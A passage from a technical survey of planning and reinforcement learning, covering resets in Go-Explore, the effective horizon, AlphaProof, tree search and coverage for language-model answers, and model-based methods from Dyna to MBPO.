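| Go-Explore, cells from game knowledge | Yes | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
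| Go-Explore without resets, cells from game knowledge | No | 97,728 | 20,093 |

The versions with game knowledge define a cell by the room and the character's position, and in Montezuma's Revenge also by the level and the keys the character holds. When choosing states in Montezuma's Revenge, the version with resets gives more weight to cells with more keys, and divides a cell's weight by ten for every level the cell is below the highest level reached.

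Yin, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning*, object that such rules are tailored to these games. The objection applies fully to the score of 1.7 million, which is 40 times what Go-Explore achieved with shrunken images. Even so, the version with shrunken images scored almost four times as much as the best earlier agent. The last row of the table suggests that good cells can matter more than resets. In that version, a trained policy walks back to the chosen cell, and it still scored more than twice as much as the version with resets and shrunken images. (The two versions also differ in how they train, so this is not a clean comparison.)

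A robot experiment separates the two factors better. A simulated arm received a reward only for putting an object on a target shelf. Go-Explore quickly found solutions for each of four target shelves. An agent without resets never found a reward, although it received bonuses for reaching rarely visited cells, used the same cells as Go-Explore, and ran for 50 times as many frames.

### Adding resets to an ordinary learner

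Yin and colleagues use a simpler rule that works with almost any learner. Before most episodes, their program draws a batch of saved states, resets to the one whose value is most uncertain, and lets the learner continue from there. The other episodes begin from the normal starting state.

One of the method's uncertainty measures is the square root of the quantity u in Confident MC-LSPI. For game screens, the method either counts visits to shrunken images or uses random network distillation (RND), in which one neural network learns to predict the output of a second network with fixed random weights. The prediction error is large for unfamiliar screens. The method approximates a core set in practice, but without the guarantee.

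They tested it on a 50-step relative of the combination lock, in which random play finds the reward once in 2^50 episodes. Within 300,000 simulator calls, only one of four learners earned noticeable reward without resets, but all four did much better with them.

The gains on Atari games were more mixed. After a billion steps of Montezuma's Revenge, a deep Q-learning agent averaged 4,421 points without resets and 6,235 with them. On Private Eye, resets raised the score from about 88,000 to 101,000. They made no clear difference on Venture, where rewards are more frequent, and neither version scored in Pitfall. Yin and colleagues suspect the Pitfall screen does not show everything the agent needs to know.

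### The same games in 2026

The method that now scores highest without hand-designed cells does not learn a policy while it explores. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, run many copies of a game in parallel, each making short bursts of random moves. When a copy loses a life, it restarts from the state of the copy with the highest score, with ties going to the least familiar state according to RND. From time to time, all the copies in a group jump to the leader's state.

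Policies trained on the resulting recordings average 196,312 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 101,972 on Pitfall. The Pitfall score almost equals that of Go-Explore with game knowledge. The method also explores under the 25% rule, so it does not need a deterministic emulator. It includes a few adjustments for individual games, such as switching off Pitfall's timer during exploration. Training the policies took far more simulated frames than exploration did.

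Agents without resets still score much lower. The best Montezuma's Revenge score that Mhammedi and Cohan list for such an agent is about 14,500. In October 2026, Lintunen and Machado presented an agent that discovers reusable skills, such as climbing down a ladder. It outscored the agents they compared it with on Montezuma's Revenge, but none of them scored above zero in Pitfall.

Researchers still disagree on how to choose the state to return to. *TopoExplore* (2026) describes a method that still uses Go-Explore's game-specific cells and level weights. *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2025) lists variants in which a language model chooses the state.

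### Why many benchmarks are easier than the worst case

Ordinary deep reinforcement learning, which explores by random actions and does not use resets, solves many other games easily. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan investigated why in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023). They tabulated in full 155 deterministic benchmark problems, made up of 67 Atari games, 55 levels of other video games and 33 grid worlds, with up to tens of millions of states. They limited horizons to between 10 and 200 steps, in some cases to keep the tables manageable. The tables let them compute exact optimal policies and check whether a learner had found one.

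PPO found an optimal policy within five million steps in 95 of the 155 problems. The best predictor of its success was whether an agent could act optimally by always taking the action that would be best if all its later actions were random. This was true of 104 of the problems, including 84% of those that PPO solved but only 40% of those it did not.

Laidlaw and colleagues turn this property into an algorithm, GORP ("Greedy Over Random Policy"). At each step, GORP tries every sequence of k actions, follows each one with random play to the end of the episode, and repeats this m times. It then fixes the first action of the sequence with the highest average reward and moves on to the next step. With A actions and horizon H, this takes

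H² × A^k × m = H² × A^E steps, where E = k + log_A m

The effective horizon is the smallest E for which GORP finds an optimal policy at least half the time.

In the 20-step combination lock, the correct first button leads to a reward only if the next 19 random presses are also correct, which happens once in about 500,000 attempts. The effective horizon is therefore about 20, as long as the real one. If the lock instead gave a reward for each correct press, a single attempt per button would be enough to find the correct one, so the effective horizon would be 1 and GORP would need 800 steps.

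Many benchmarks are more like the second lock. For the first 50 steps of Freeway, a game about crossing a road, the worst-case bound is about 10^25 steps. The effective horizon is at most 10.2, which gives a bound of about 180 million, and PPO needed fewer than 1.5 million. Across the problems PPO solved, the worst-case bound was typically off by a factor of 7 × 10^10, and the effective-horizon bound by a factor of 31. A standard bound for optimistic learners, S × A × H, was slightly closer, typically off by a factor of 20, but it ranked problems by difficulty poorly, with a rank correlation of 0.26 compared with 0.81 for the effective horizon.

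Exponential lower bounds are a poor guide to the difficulty of these benchmarks, because random play reveals which actions are good. This may not hold for planning problems in general, because people tend to choose benchmarks on which learners can make some progress, and all 155 problems are deterministic. Calculating the effective horizon requires the full table, so the measure helps explain why a learner succeeded but is hard to use for predicting success on a large new problem.

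The effective horizon may also explain why resets help in Montezuma's Revenge. From a saved state ten steps before a reward, random play only has to get ten steps right. Replacing random play with a policy that has already learned something can also shorten the effective horizon. This is essential in mathematics, because random text almost never forms a proof.

### AlphaProof

Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that searches for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They treat Lean as a deterministic MDP:

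- A state consists of the facts established so far and the goals that remain to be proved.
- An action is a tactic, a line of text that instructs Lean to carry out a proof step. Lean rejects invalid tactics.
- Every tactic has a reward of −1, so shorter proofs are better.

Suppose the theorem is "if P and Q, then Q and P". The first tactic assumes "P and Q", which leaves the goal "Q and P". The second splits this into two goals, Q and P, each of which takes one more tactic to prove. At −1 per tactic, the total reward would normally be −4, but AlphaProof counts only the longest branch, which gives −3. This encourages it to split a goal into parts of similar difficulty.

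The model is exact, and the program can save and restore any state it has reached. The difficulty is that there are infinitely many possible tactics and no intermediate sign of success. AlphaProof relies on a neural network with 3 billion parameters, which suggests tactics for a state and estimates how many steps remain. The network guides a tree search similar to AlphaZero's, with three main changes:

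- In states that the search visits often, it asks the network for additional tactics, since the first suggestions may not include the right one.
- When a tactic splits a goal, the search concentrates on the part that looks hardest, because the proof needs all the parts.
- The search never commits to a tactic. AlphaZero has to choose a move before its opponent replies, but AlphaProof can keep extending a single tree until it finds a complete proof or runs out of time.

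AlphaProof's network first learned from code, mathematical text and about 300,000 steps of human-written Lean proofs. A language model then translated about a million problems into about 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them, and each proof or disproof became training data. Even a mistranslated problem was useful, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statement. This proving and training took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU-day is one Google AI chip running for a day), and the translation took another 100,000.

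### Learning to prove a single theorem

If a long search fails, AlphaProof trains on the problem itself. Hubert and colleagues call this test-time reinforcement learning. AlphaProof learns only from successful attempts, and a theorem it cannot prove provides no training data, so a language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the theorem, including special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. A copy of the trained network then trains on the variants and the original theorem with the same learning algorithm as before, and stops when it has proved the original.

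This uses a reinforcement learning algorithm as a planner for one problem. The network may not improve at other theorems, but that does not matter, because the output is a fixed list of tactics that anyone can check without the network.

Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), without geometry, and from the Putnam competition for undergraduates:

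| Method | Computation per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Tree search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time learning | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time learning | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Practising for 500 TPU-days on each of 160 theorems would take as much computation as the entire main training run. Test-time learning also used at least 100 times as much computation as the longest search, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from learning rather than from the extra computation.

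At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. Experts first translated the problems into Lean by hand, and each proof then took two to three days of test-time learning. A separate system solved the geometry problem, but the two combinatorics problems remained unsolved. The combined score of 28 out of 42 was one point short of a gold medal.

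## Text generation as planning with known dynamics

In AlphaProof, an action is a line of text, and Lean computes the state that follows. Ordinary text generation doesn't need a program like Lean, because the next state is the current text with the new text added. A language model is a neural network that takes a text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To write an answer, a program draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

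Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, describe this process as a token-level MDP:

- The state is the prompt plus all the text so far.
- An action is the next token, or a block of tokens such as a sentence.
- The transition appends the action to the text, so nothing about it is random.
- The reward often comes only at the end, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

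A planner therefore has an exact model of the dynamics. It can also reset to any state by giving the network that state's prefix (the prompt and the first part of the answer). Only the reward may be unknown, for example if it comes from human raters. The language model is a policy rather than a simulator, much like AlphaZero's move probabilities.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^10, or about 10^47, possible texts of ten tokens. Each is a separate state, so the MDP is a tree like the one in the lower bound by Kearns and colleagues. No general planner can search such a tree efficiently, and coverability doesn't help. To do better, a planner has to rely on the language model or on some pattern in the rewards.

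### Coverage of the base model

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study how much a base model helps. A base model has learned from existing text but not yet from the reward. Their planner can draw answers from the model and query the reward of an answer it has drawn. They count reward queries to measure how much feedback the planner needs, and separately count draws as a proxy for computation.

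The planner looks for a policy that maximises the average reward minus β times the policy's divergence from the base model. Divergence here means Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The best policy π* multiplies the base model's probability for an answer y to a prompt x by exp(r(x, y)/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. The coverage coefficient is

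C_cov = the largest π*(y | x) / π_base(y | x) over all prompts x and answers y

A small coefficient means that the base model already gives good answers fairly often.

Suppose a question has one correct answer, worth 1, and the base model gives it once in 10,000 attempts. With β = 0.05, exp(1/β) is about 485 million, so the best policy gives the correct answer almost every time, and C_cov is about 10,000. With β = 0.2, exp(1/β) is only 148. The penalty then keeps the best policy so close to the base model that the policy gives the correct answer only 1.5% of the time, and C_cov is 146.

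The simplest planner, best-of-N, draws N answers and returns the one with the highest reward. In the example, 10,000 draws include the correct answer with probability 63%, and 30,000 draws with probability 95%. If each answer has 1,000 tokens, 30,000 draws take 30 million tokens, which is a lot for one question but far less than enumerating 10^47 texts would take.

Foster and colleagues prove that planners of this kind cannot do much better in general. They assume that the reward is linear in d features of the prompt and the answer, which the planner sees only for answers it has drawn. In the worst case, the planner must either query the rewards of an eighth of all possible answers or make a number of draws on the order of the smallest of

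C_cov, exp(1/(2β)) and exp(β² × d/2)

With β = 0.05 and 8,000 features, the last two are both about 22,000. Getting an answer that the base model gives once in 10,000 attempts can therefore take on the order of 10,000 draws.

The bound holds even if the planner can also sample from adjusted models, which multiply the base model's probabilities by exp(θ · φ(x, y)/β) for any weights θ the planner chooses. In the proof, an adjusted model often produces the one good answer only if θ points almost exactly in the right direction. The planner can either try different directions, which takes a number of attempts exponential in d, or keep sampling from the base model until the answer appears.

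### SpannerSampling

Best-of-N needs a reward for every answer it draws, which is impractical if experts have to grade them. An earlier optimistic learner, XPO, needs only about d²/ε² reward queries for a loss of ε, no matter how poor the coverage is. But before each round it has to solve an optimisation problem that has no known polynomial-time method.

Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, needs few reward queries and a number of draws polynomial in C_cov. It first builds a core set, which they call a spanner:

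1. Draw two answers to a prompt from the base model and subtract one's features from the other's.
2. Compute how uncertain the reward difference is, given the pairs already in the core set. The formula is essentially the test on u in Confident MC-LSPI.
3. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, query both rewards, add the pair to the core set and go on to the next prompt. Otherwise, discard the pair and draw another, up to a fixed limit per prompt.

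Only a limited number of pairs can fail the test, so the planner can raise the limit on draws without needing many more rewards. It then explores:

1. Fit the weights θ to all the observed reward differences by least squares.
2. Draw a comparison answer from the base model. Estimate how much better any other answer is from θ, but set the estimate to zero if the pair fails the uncertainty test.
3. Keep drawing answers from the base model, accepting each with a probability proportional to exp(estimate/β), until one is accepted.
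4. Query the rewards of the accepted answer and the comparison answer, add them to the data and repeat.

Finally, SpannerSampling returns one of the policies from the third step at random. Setting uncertain estimates to zero keeps the third step manageable. Otherwise, a wrong θ could favour answers that the base model almost never gives, and the planner might have to reject an enormous number of draws.

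If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bounds are, up to constants and logarithms,

reward queries = d²/(β × min(ε, β)), and draws = C_cov/β² × (reward queries)²

With d = 10, β = ε = 0.05 and C_cov = 10,000, the bounds are 40,000 reward queries and 6 × 10^15 draws. For a single question, best-of-N needs far fewer of both. SpannerSampling has an advantage when good answers are rarer and there are many questions. If the base model gives the correct answer once in 10 million attempts, the bound on reward queries is still 40,000, whereas best-of-N needs about 10 million per question. SpannerSampling can also reuse its weights on new questions without more reward queries.

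Answering a new question still takes many draws. With C_cov = 10,000 and a 1% chance of failure, the pseudocode draws at least 14 million answers to produce one.

*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler version of the idea. The program draws a large pool of answers, uses the network's internal activations to choose a varied subset, and checks only that subset. With a 14-billion-parameter model, this made checking over 50% more efficient on most of the tasks tested. The method did not save computation compared with plain sampling, because the program still had to generate the whole pool.

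A more common approach is to change the training objective, for example by adding a bonus for novelty, and then explore with the trained model. Foster and colleagues also prove that, under the randomised exponential time hypothesis, no algorithm that explores only with adjusted models of the form above can combine few reward queries with polynomial computation. The proof encodes a logical formula in the features. Unless θ satisfies a large part of the formula, the adjusted model nearly always returns an empty answer, which gives the learner no information about the rewards. SpannerSampling can solve the same problems by filtering answers from the base model, so the difficulty, as with OLIVE, comes from how the learner explores.

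### Exploring one step at a time

So far, a whole answer has counted as one action. Suppose instead that the correct answer has four steps, and the base model gets each one right with probability 1/10 when the previous steps are correct. It still gives the complete answer only once in 10,000 attempts on average. But if a planner can recognise a correct step and returns to the last correct prefix after each mistake, it needs only about ten draws per step, or 40 in total.

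Foster and colleagues define a second coverage coefficient, the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities for a single step. In the example it is about 10 instead of 10,000, and it can be 2 when the coefficient for whole answers is 2^H. Their multi-turn version of SpannerSampling works backwards from the last step, with a core set of prefixes for each step. The number of draws is polynomial in the per-step coefficient.

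The multi-turn version also assumes, roughly, that the best achievable value after each step is linear in the features. Linear rewards for whole answers do not guarantee this. Its polynomial bound is much worse than SpannerSampling's, and Foster and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept.

Rege (2026), in *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training*, gives an example in which resets make an exponential difference. A model follows a hidden path of tokens. At each step it chooses the right token with a fixed probability, and after any mistake it picks tokens uniformly at random. Suppose the path has 41 tokens, the vocabulary has 50,000 and the probability is 1/2. By Rege's formulas, a planner that always starts from the beginning needs at least 370 billion attempts to identify the last token reliably, even if it sees the model's probabilities for every token along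 the way. With resets, 141 draws at each step, or 5,781 in total, reveal the whole path with 95% probability.

The example is easy in that the right token is always the one the model rates most likely, so choosing the most likely token at every step would also find the path. On a hard maths problem, the most likely step may be wrong, so the planner needs another way to identify a good one.

### Judging unfinished answers

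Many systems train a second network to estimate how likely an unfinished answer is to turn out well. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) shows that exact estimates would be enough to sample good answers efficiently, one step at a time. But computing them exactly is usually intractable, and small errors can add up over a long text.

In one of their examples, texts are made of the letters a, b and c, and are valid if they contain no c. A valid text of 10,000 letters should contain about 5,000 a's, typically give or take 50. If the network overestimates the value of a text by 5% whenever its last letter is a, a program that follows the network's estimates writes about 5,122 a's. The small errors in each choice add up to a noticeable difference in the text as a whole.

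Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm, VGB, sometimes erases the last step, with a probability that depends on the value estimates. Erasing steps keeps the total error from growing with the length of the text for a broad class of errors, but it can't correct every kind. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, search with an approximate reward model still takes time exponential in the length of the text.

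### DeepSeek's failed tree search

The company DeepSeek ran into these difficulties when it tried to copy AlphaZero's training method. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the attempt. A language model divided its answers into steps, and a tree search guided by a value network looked for correct answers. DeepSeek then trained both the language model and the value network on the answers the search found, and repeated the process.

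The report gives two reasons why this failed to scale. Text has far more possible continuations than a chess position, so DeepSeek limited the number of continuations at each step, which could leave the search stuck on mediocre answers. Training a value network to evaluate individual steps was also hard, so the networks did not keep improving each other as AlphaZero's did. The account of the attempt does not include scores or the amount of compute used. DeepSeek cautions that the failure does not show the approach cannot work, and writes that tree search can improve answers if a good value network already exists.

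DeepSeek had more success with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model mainly for correct final answers. The resulting model, R1, solved 79.8% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, in a single attempt. DeepSeek-V3, which was built on the same base model but isn't trained to reason at length, solved 39.2%. Taking R1's most common answer over many attempts raised its score to 86.7%, and at least one of 64 attempts was correct on 90.0% of the problems.

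Repeated sampling helped a weaker model much less. Voting among 64 attempts raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o only from 9.3% to 13.4%. On another set of competition problems, R1 solved 61.8% using about 8,800 tokens per problem, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% using about 700. Voting among 16 GPT-4o attempts used more tokens than R1 but barely improved GPT-4o's score.

DeepSeek's explanation is that independent attempts cannot build on one another, whereas R1 checks its work and tries other approaches within a single long answer. R1 can do this because the state contains everything it has written, including its failed ideas. It can therefore return to an earlier idea without a reset, and the search becomes part of the policy.

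*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that, in competition maths and coding, independent attempts did better than repeatedly revising earlier solutions. One of its hypotheses is that models explore less once they have seen their previous answers.

### Later successes with tree search

Ugadiarov and colleagues compared search methods on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and Game24, in which the player has to make 24 from four numbers. They used Llama2-7B, a small model from 2023, and trained a value network for each task. The best-of-32 baseline used the same value network to choose among complete answers:

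| Method | GSM8K tokens | GSM8K score | Game24 tokens | Game24 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 32 answers | 3,500 | 53.4% | 2,500 | 54.1% |
| AlphaZero-style search, medium | 6,000–8,000 | 56.7% | 2,000–4,000 | 84.3% |
| AlphaZero-style search, large | 16,000–18,000 | 53.6% | 4,000–6,000 | 82.9% |
| ReSCALE, large | 16,000–18,000 | 58.4% | 4,000–6,000 | 85.3% |

The AlphaZero-style search got worse with more computation because it concentrated its simulations on a few steps and explored the others too little. Ugadiarov and colleagues' method, ReSCALE, instead divides its simulations evenly among the candidate steps, drops the worse half and repeats. With eight candidates and 24 simulations, it tries all eight once, then the best four twice more, then the best two four times more.

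Search helped much more on Game24 than on GSM8K. A likely reason is that the numbers left after each step in Game24 determine whether the player can still reach 24, so an unfinished solution is relatively easy to judge. Lean similarly makes it easier for AlphaProof to judge an unfinished proof.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSearch*, used tree search during training instead. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already had about 24,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, and measured its average score on six maths benchmarks:

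| Further training | GPU-hours | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.70% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 326 | 61.78% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 1,883 | 62.02% |
| Reinforcement learning with tree search | 330 | 62.95% |

Wu and colleagues argue that ordinary sampling keeps producing similar answers, while tree search reaches less likely lines of reasoning and shows which steps lead to correct answers. But the gain is small and depends on how the method is implemented. Their first version, with a basic tree search, scored 60.27%, below the starting model. Most of the later improvement came from changing how training used the search results.

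*Can I Have Your Order?* (2026) reports a larger gain with a diffusion language model, which can fill in parts of a text in any order. Using tree search to choose the order gave an average of 74.5% on six benchmarks, compared with 68.0% without search and 61.8% for best-of-N with the same amount of computation. Best-of-N did worse than a single ordinary answer, so the confidence score it used to choose among answers was evidently a poor guide. The comparison is therefore little evidence about how tree search would compare with sampling that uses a reliable checker.

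*Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (2026) notes that tree search can need fewer samples than best-of-N when the signal at each step is informative, which fits most of these results. But best-of-N only needs to judge complete answers and can generate them all in parallel. How large the differences are in general is hard to say, because some papers count tokens and others count GPU-hours. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls for a standard way to report computation.

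### Coverage during reinforcement learning

No tree search result for general text comes close to R1's improvement on AIME, and a trained policy needs no value network or search when it answers. But reinforcement learning also depends on coverage. If a training step samples 16 answers to a question and the model is right once in 10,000 attempts, a correct answer appears about once in 625 steps. Until then, a reward given only for correct answers gives the model nothing to learn from on that question.

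*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tested this directly. A model that produced the desired output about 3.5% of the time before training made little progress for 40 steps, then learned to produce it reliably. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned. The two models differ in other ways, but the same pattern appeared when the experimenters fine-tuned a model to raise or lower its initial probability of producing the output.

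Coverage can also shrink during training. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) points out that best-of-N always samples from the base model, whereas reinforcement learning samples from a policy that keeps changing. In *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026), reinforcement learning made a 1.7-billion-parameter model more accurate on single attempts, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 51.2% to 48.3%. A 4-billion-parameter model did not have this loss, although the comparison is less clear because its untrained version often hit the length limit.

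Tuyls and colleagues reduced this loss by adding a reward bonus for unusual answers, using the same features as in their selection experiment. On AIME 2024, their 7-billion-parameter model solved as many problems in 80 attempts as a model with standard training did in 256.

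## Training a policy inside a learned model: from Dyna to Dreamer 4

The planners discussed so far had an exact model, such as a table, a game emulator, Lean, or the rule that appends a token to a text. Nobody has an exact model of a kitchen or a crowded road, but an agent can learn a world model, usually a neural network that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action.

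The most direct way to use a world model is to run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm in it, with the same wrapper program as for an exact model. This reduces the real experience needed, but the algorithm's guarantees apply to the MDP that the model defines, which differs slightly from the real one.

### Dyna

Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming*, introduced Dyna, which learns from real and simulated steps in the same way. The version called Dyna-Q keeps a table Q of action values and a table that serves as the model. For a deterministic environment, it works as follows:

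```
repeat:
    x = the current state
    a = the action with the highest Q[x, a]
    r, y = reward and next state after taking a in the real environment
    update(x, a, r, y)
    model[x, a] = (r, y)
    repeat k times:
        x, a = a randomly chosen state and action
        r, y = model[x, a]
        update(x, a, r, y)

update(x, a, r, y):
    Q[x, a] = Q[x, a] + β · (r + γ · (largest Q[y, b] over all b) − Q[x, a])
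```

The update moves Q[x, a] a fraction β of the way towards the value that the Bellman equation gives for this step. With k = 0, this is ordinary Q-learning. A larger k requires more computation per real step.

Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* tests a close relative of Dyna-Q in a 6-by-9 maze where only the goal gives a reward. Without simulated steps, the agent learns only the last move before the goal on its first trip, and about one more move on each later trip. With 100 simulated steps per real step, the agent spreads the value of the goal backwards through the model while it is still walking, and it usually finds the best route by its fourth trip.

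Two further experiments changed the maze after the agent had learned it. In the first, a wall blocked the short route and a longer one opened. Dyna-Q kept walking into the wall, corrected its model and found the new route after about 800 steps. In the second, a shortcut opened while the old route stayed available, and plain Dyna-Q never found the shortcut. Its model still had a wall there, so more planning would not lead the agent to check. Sutton solved this by adding a bonus for actions the agent had not tried for a long time, though this made the agent waste some steps when nothing had changed.

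When a model overestimates how good a route is, the agent therefore tends to correct the error by trying the route and observing the result. This works only if the agent can keep acting in the real environment.

### How model errors become value errors

Kearns and Singh's simulation lemma bounds how much a policy's value in the model can differ from its real value. The lemma applies when every predicted reward is off by at most ε_R and the L1 error in every state is at most ε_T. The L1 error is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true next-state probabilities. With ε_T = 0.01, the model misplaces at most half a percent of the probability.

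Fix a policy, and let V(s) be its real value and V̂(s) its value in the model. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other gives

V(s) − V̂(s) = (r − r̂) + γ · Σ P(s′) · (V(s′) − V̂(s′)) + γ · Σ (P(s′) − P̂(s′)) · V̂(s′)

where hats mark the model's quantities, and r, P and their estimates are those for state s under the policy. Let D be the largest difference between V and V̂ in any state. We can bound the three terms separately:

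- The reward error is at most ε_R.
- The second term averages differences at the next state, so it is at most γ × D.
- The third term is largest if the misplaced probability, ε_T/2, moves from a state worth H = 1/(1 − γ) to a state worth nothing. It is at most γ × ε_T × H/2.

So D is at most ε_R + γD + γε_T H/2. Solving for D gives

D ≤ H × ε_R + γ × ε_T × H²/2

With γ = 0.99, exact rewards and ε_T = 0.01, the bound is 0.99 × 0.01 × 100²/2 = 49.5, on a scale from 0 to 100. An error of half a percent per step can make the predicted value almost useless. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that reward errors matter less because their effect grows with H instead of H². A reward error of 0.01 adds at most 1 point here.

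Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that the classic bound counts some errors twice. It allows the model to misplace another half a percent of the probability at every step, even when the simulated path has already gone wrong. They track the part of the probability on which the model and the real environment still agree, which is at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t after t steps. After 100 steps, it is at least 61% in the example. This leads to the best possible bound:

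| γ | Largest possible value | Classic bound, ε_T = 0.01 | Best possible bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 4,995 | 833 |

A simple case reaches the bound. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 per step while it stays upright, and has a 0.5% chance per step of falling permanently. If the model predicts that the robot never falls, the value computed with the model is 100, while the true value is 66.9.

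The bound on the loss is twice as large for a policy that an algorithm has optimised in the model, because the model may underestimate the value of the best policy by 33.1 and overestimate the value of the chosen one by 33.1. A policy that comes within ε of the optimum inside the model can therefore be up to 66.2 + ε worse than the best policy in the real environment. More training in the model reduces ε but not the 66.2.

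Most models do better than the worst case. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) tested a related bound for deterministic environments in which similar states and actions have similar outcomes. The bound held in all 525 test cases, and in the median case the error was about 1/65 of the bound. In a few cases, however, the error came within 0.1% of the bound, so assuming the typical case would be unsafe.

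### Why a rough table can be good enough

The simulation lemma can give a very weak guarantee for planning with an estimated table. The earlier example has a million states, ten actions, γ = 0.9 and 1,000 simulator samples for each state-action pair. If an action leads to every state with equal probability, its estimated row has at most 1,000 nonzero entries, so it misses at least 99.9% of the possible next states. The row's L1 error is then at least 1.998, out of a maximum of 2, and Lobel and Parr's bound on the value error is about 9, out of a maximum of 10.

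Yet the H³/δ² bound for sampled tables requires roughly 1,000 samples per state-action pair for a loss of 1. Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2019) proved in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* that this bound holds for the policy the planner finds, not just for its value estimates.

Both results are correct, but they make different assumptions about the model's errors. The lemma must hold even for a model that leaves out exactly the best next states. Random sampling leaves out states regardless of their value, so the effects of omitting good and bad states mostly cancel in the average of V* over the next states, which is mainly what the planner needs.

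The proof must account for the planner choosing and evaluating its policy with the same samples, which may lead it to favour a policy that looks good by luck. Agarwal and colleagues therefore examine one state s at a time and replace it with an end state of fixed value u. The values of all the other states then don't depend on the samples drawn at s, so standard bounds for averages apply to those samples. They repeat the argument for a fine grid of values u, one of which is close to the value of s in the estimated table.

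The theorem allows any planning algorithm, but it has to be accurate. If its policy is within ε_opt of optimal in the estimated table, the real loss can grow by up to 9 × H × ε_opt. With H = 100, keeping this increase below 1 requires an ε_opt of at most about 0.001. The policy also has to be this good from every state, whereas many online learners guarantee a good result only from the start state.

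A neural world model usually lacks both properties the theorem relies on. Its data come from the states the agent happened to visit, not from equally many samples of every state-action pair, and its errors can be systematic. Timor and colleagues show how random and systematic errors differ in their effects for a learned reward. Random errors with an average of zero make policy training noisier, but simulating more episodes averages them out. If the reward model consistently overrates some behaviour, more episodes only teach the policy that behaviour more reliably. This is one form of model exploitation, the tendency of an optimiser to settle on policies that the model overrates.

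### MBPO's short rollouts

One remedy is to simulate only a few steps at a time. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second version of the lemma that replaces the worst-case model error with the average error on the collected data and adds a penalty for how much the evaluated policy differs from the one that collected the data. A long simulated episode under a new policy is risky because errors accumulate and the episode drifts away from the data.

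Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, introduced MBPO ("Model-Based Policy Optimization"), which starts its simulations from real states:

1. Train several neural networks on all real steps so far. Each predicts a range of possible next states and rewards.
2. Act in the real environment with the current policy and record the result.
3. Pick recorded states at random, and simulate the current policy for k steps from each. At each step, a randomly chosen network makes the prediction.
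4. Improve the policy on the simulated steps with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard learner that needs no model.

With k = 1, this resembles Dyna. Using several networks helps limit model exploitation, because they tend to disagree where data are scarce, and a policy can't easily exploit the mistakes of only one.

Janner and colleagues derived a bound on the difference between real and simulated returns in order to choose k. Longer simulations reduce one part of the bound, because recorded states come from older policies and the current policy would visit different ones. They increase another part, because every simulated step adds model error. By their formula, going from k to k + 1 steps improves the bound only if

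γ^k × (policy change) > model error per step

where the policy change is the share of action probability that differs between the old and the new policy. At first, they could bound the model's error under the new policy only by its error on old data plus twice the policy change. This sum is always larger than the policy change, so the best k was zero and the theory advised against using the model at all.

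They then measured how the error grows as the policy changes. It grew more slowly than assumed in the bound, especially for models trained on more data. With γ = 0.99, the formula gives a recommended length of 11 steps if the measured error is 90% of the policy change, and 69 steps if it is 50%. The argument for using the model therefore depends on a measurement of how well neural networks generalise and is not a guarantee.

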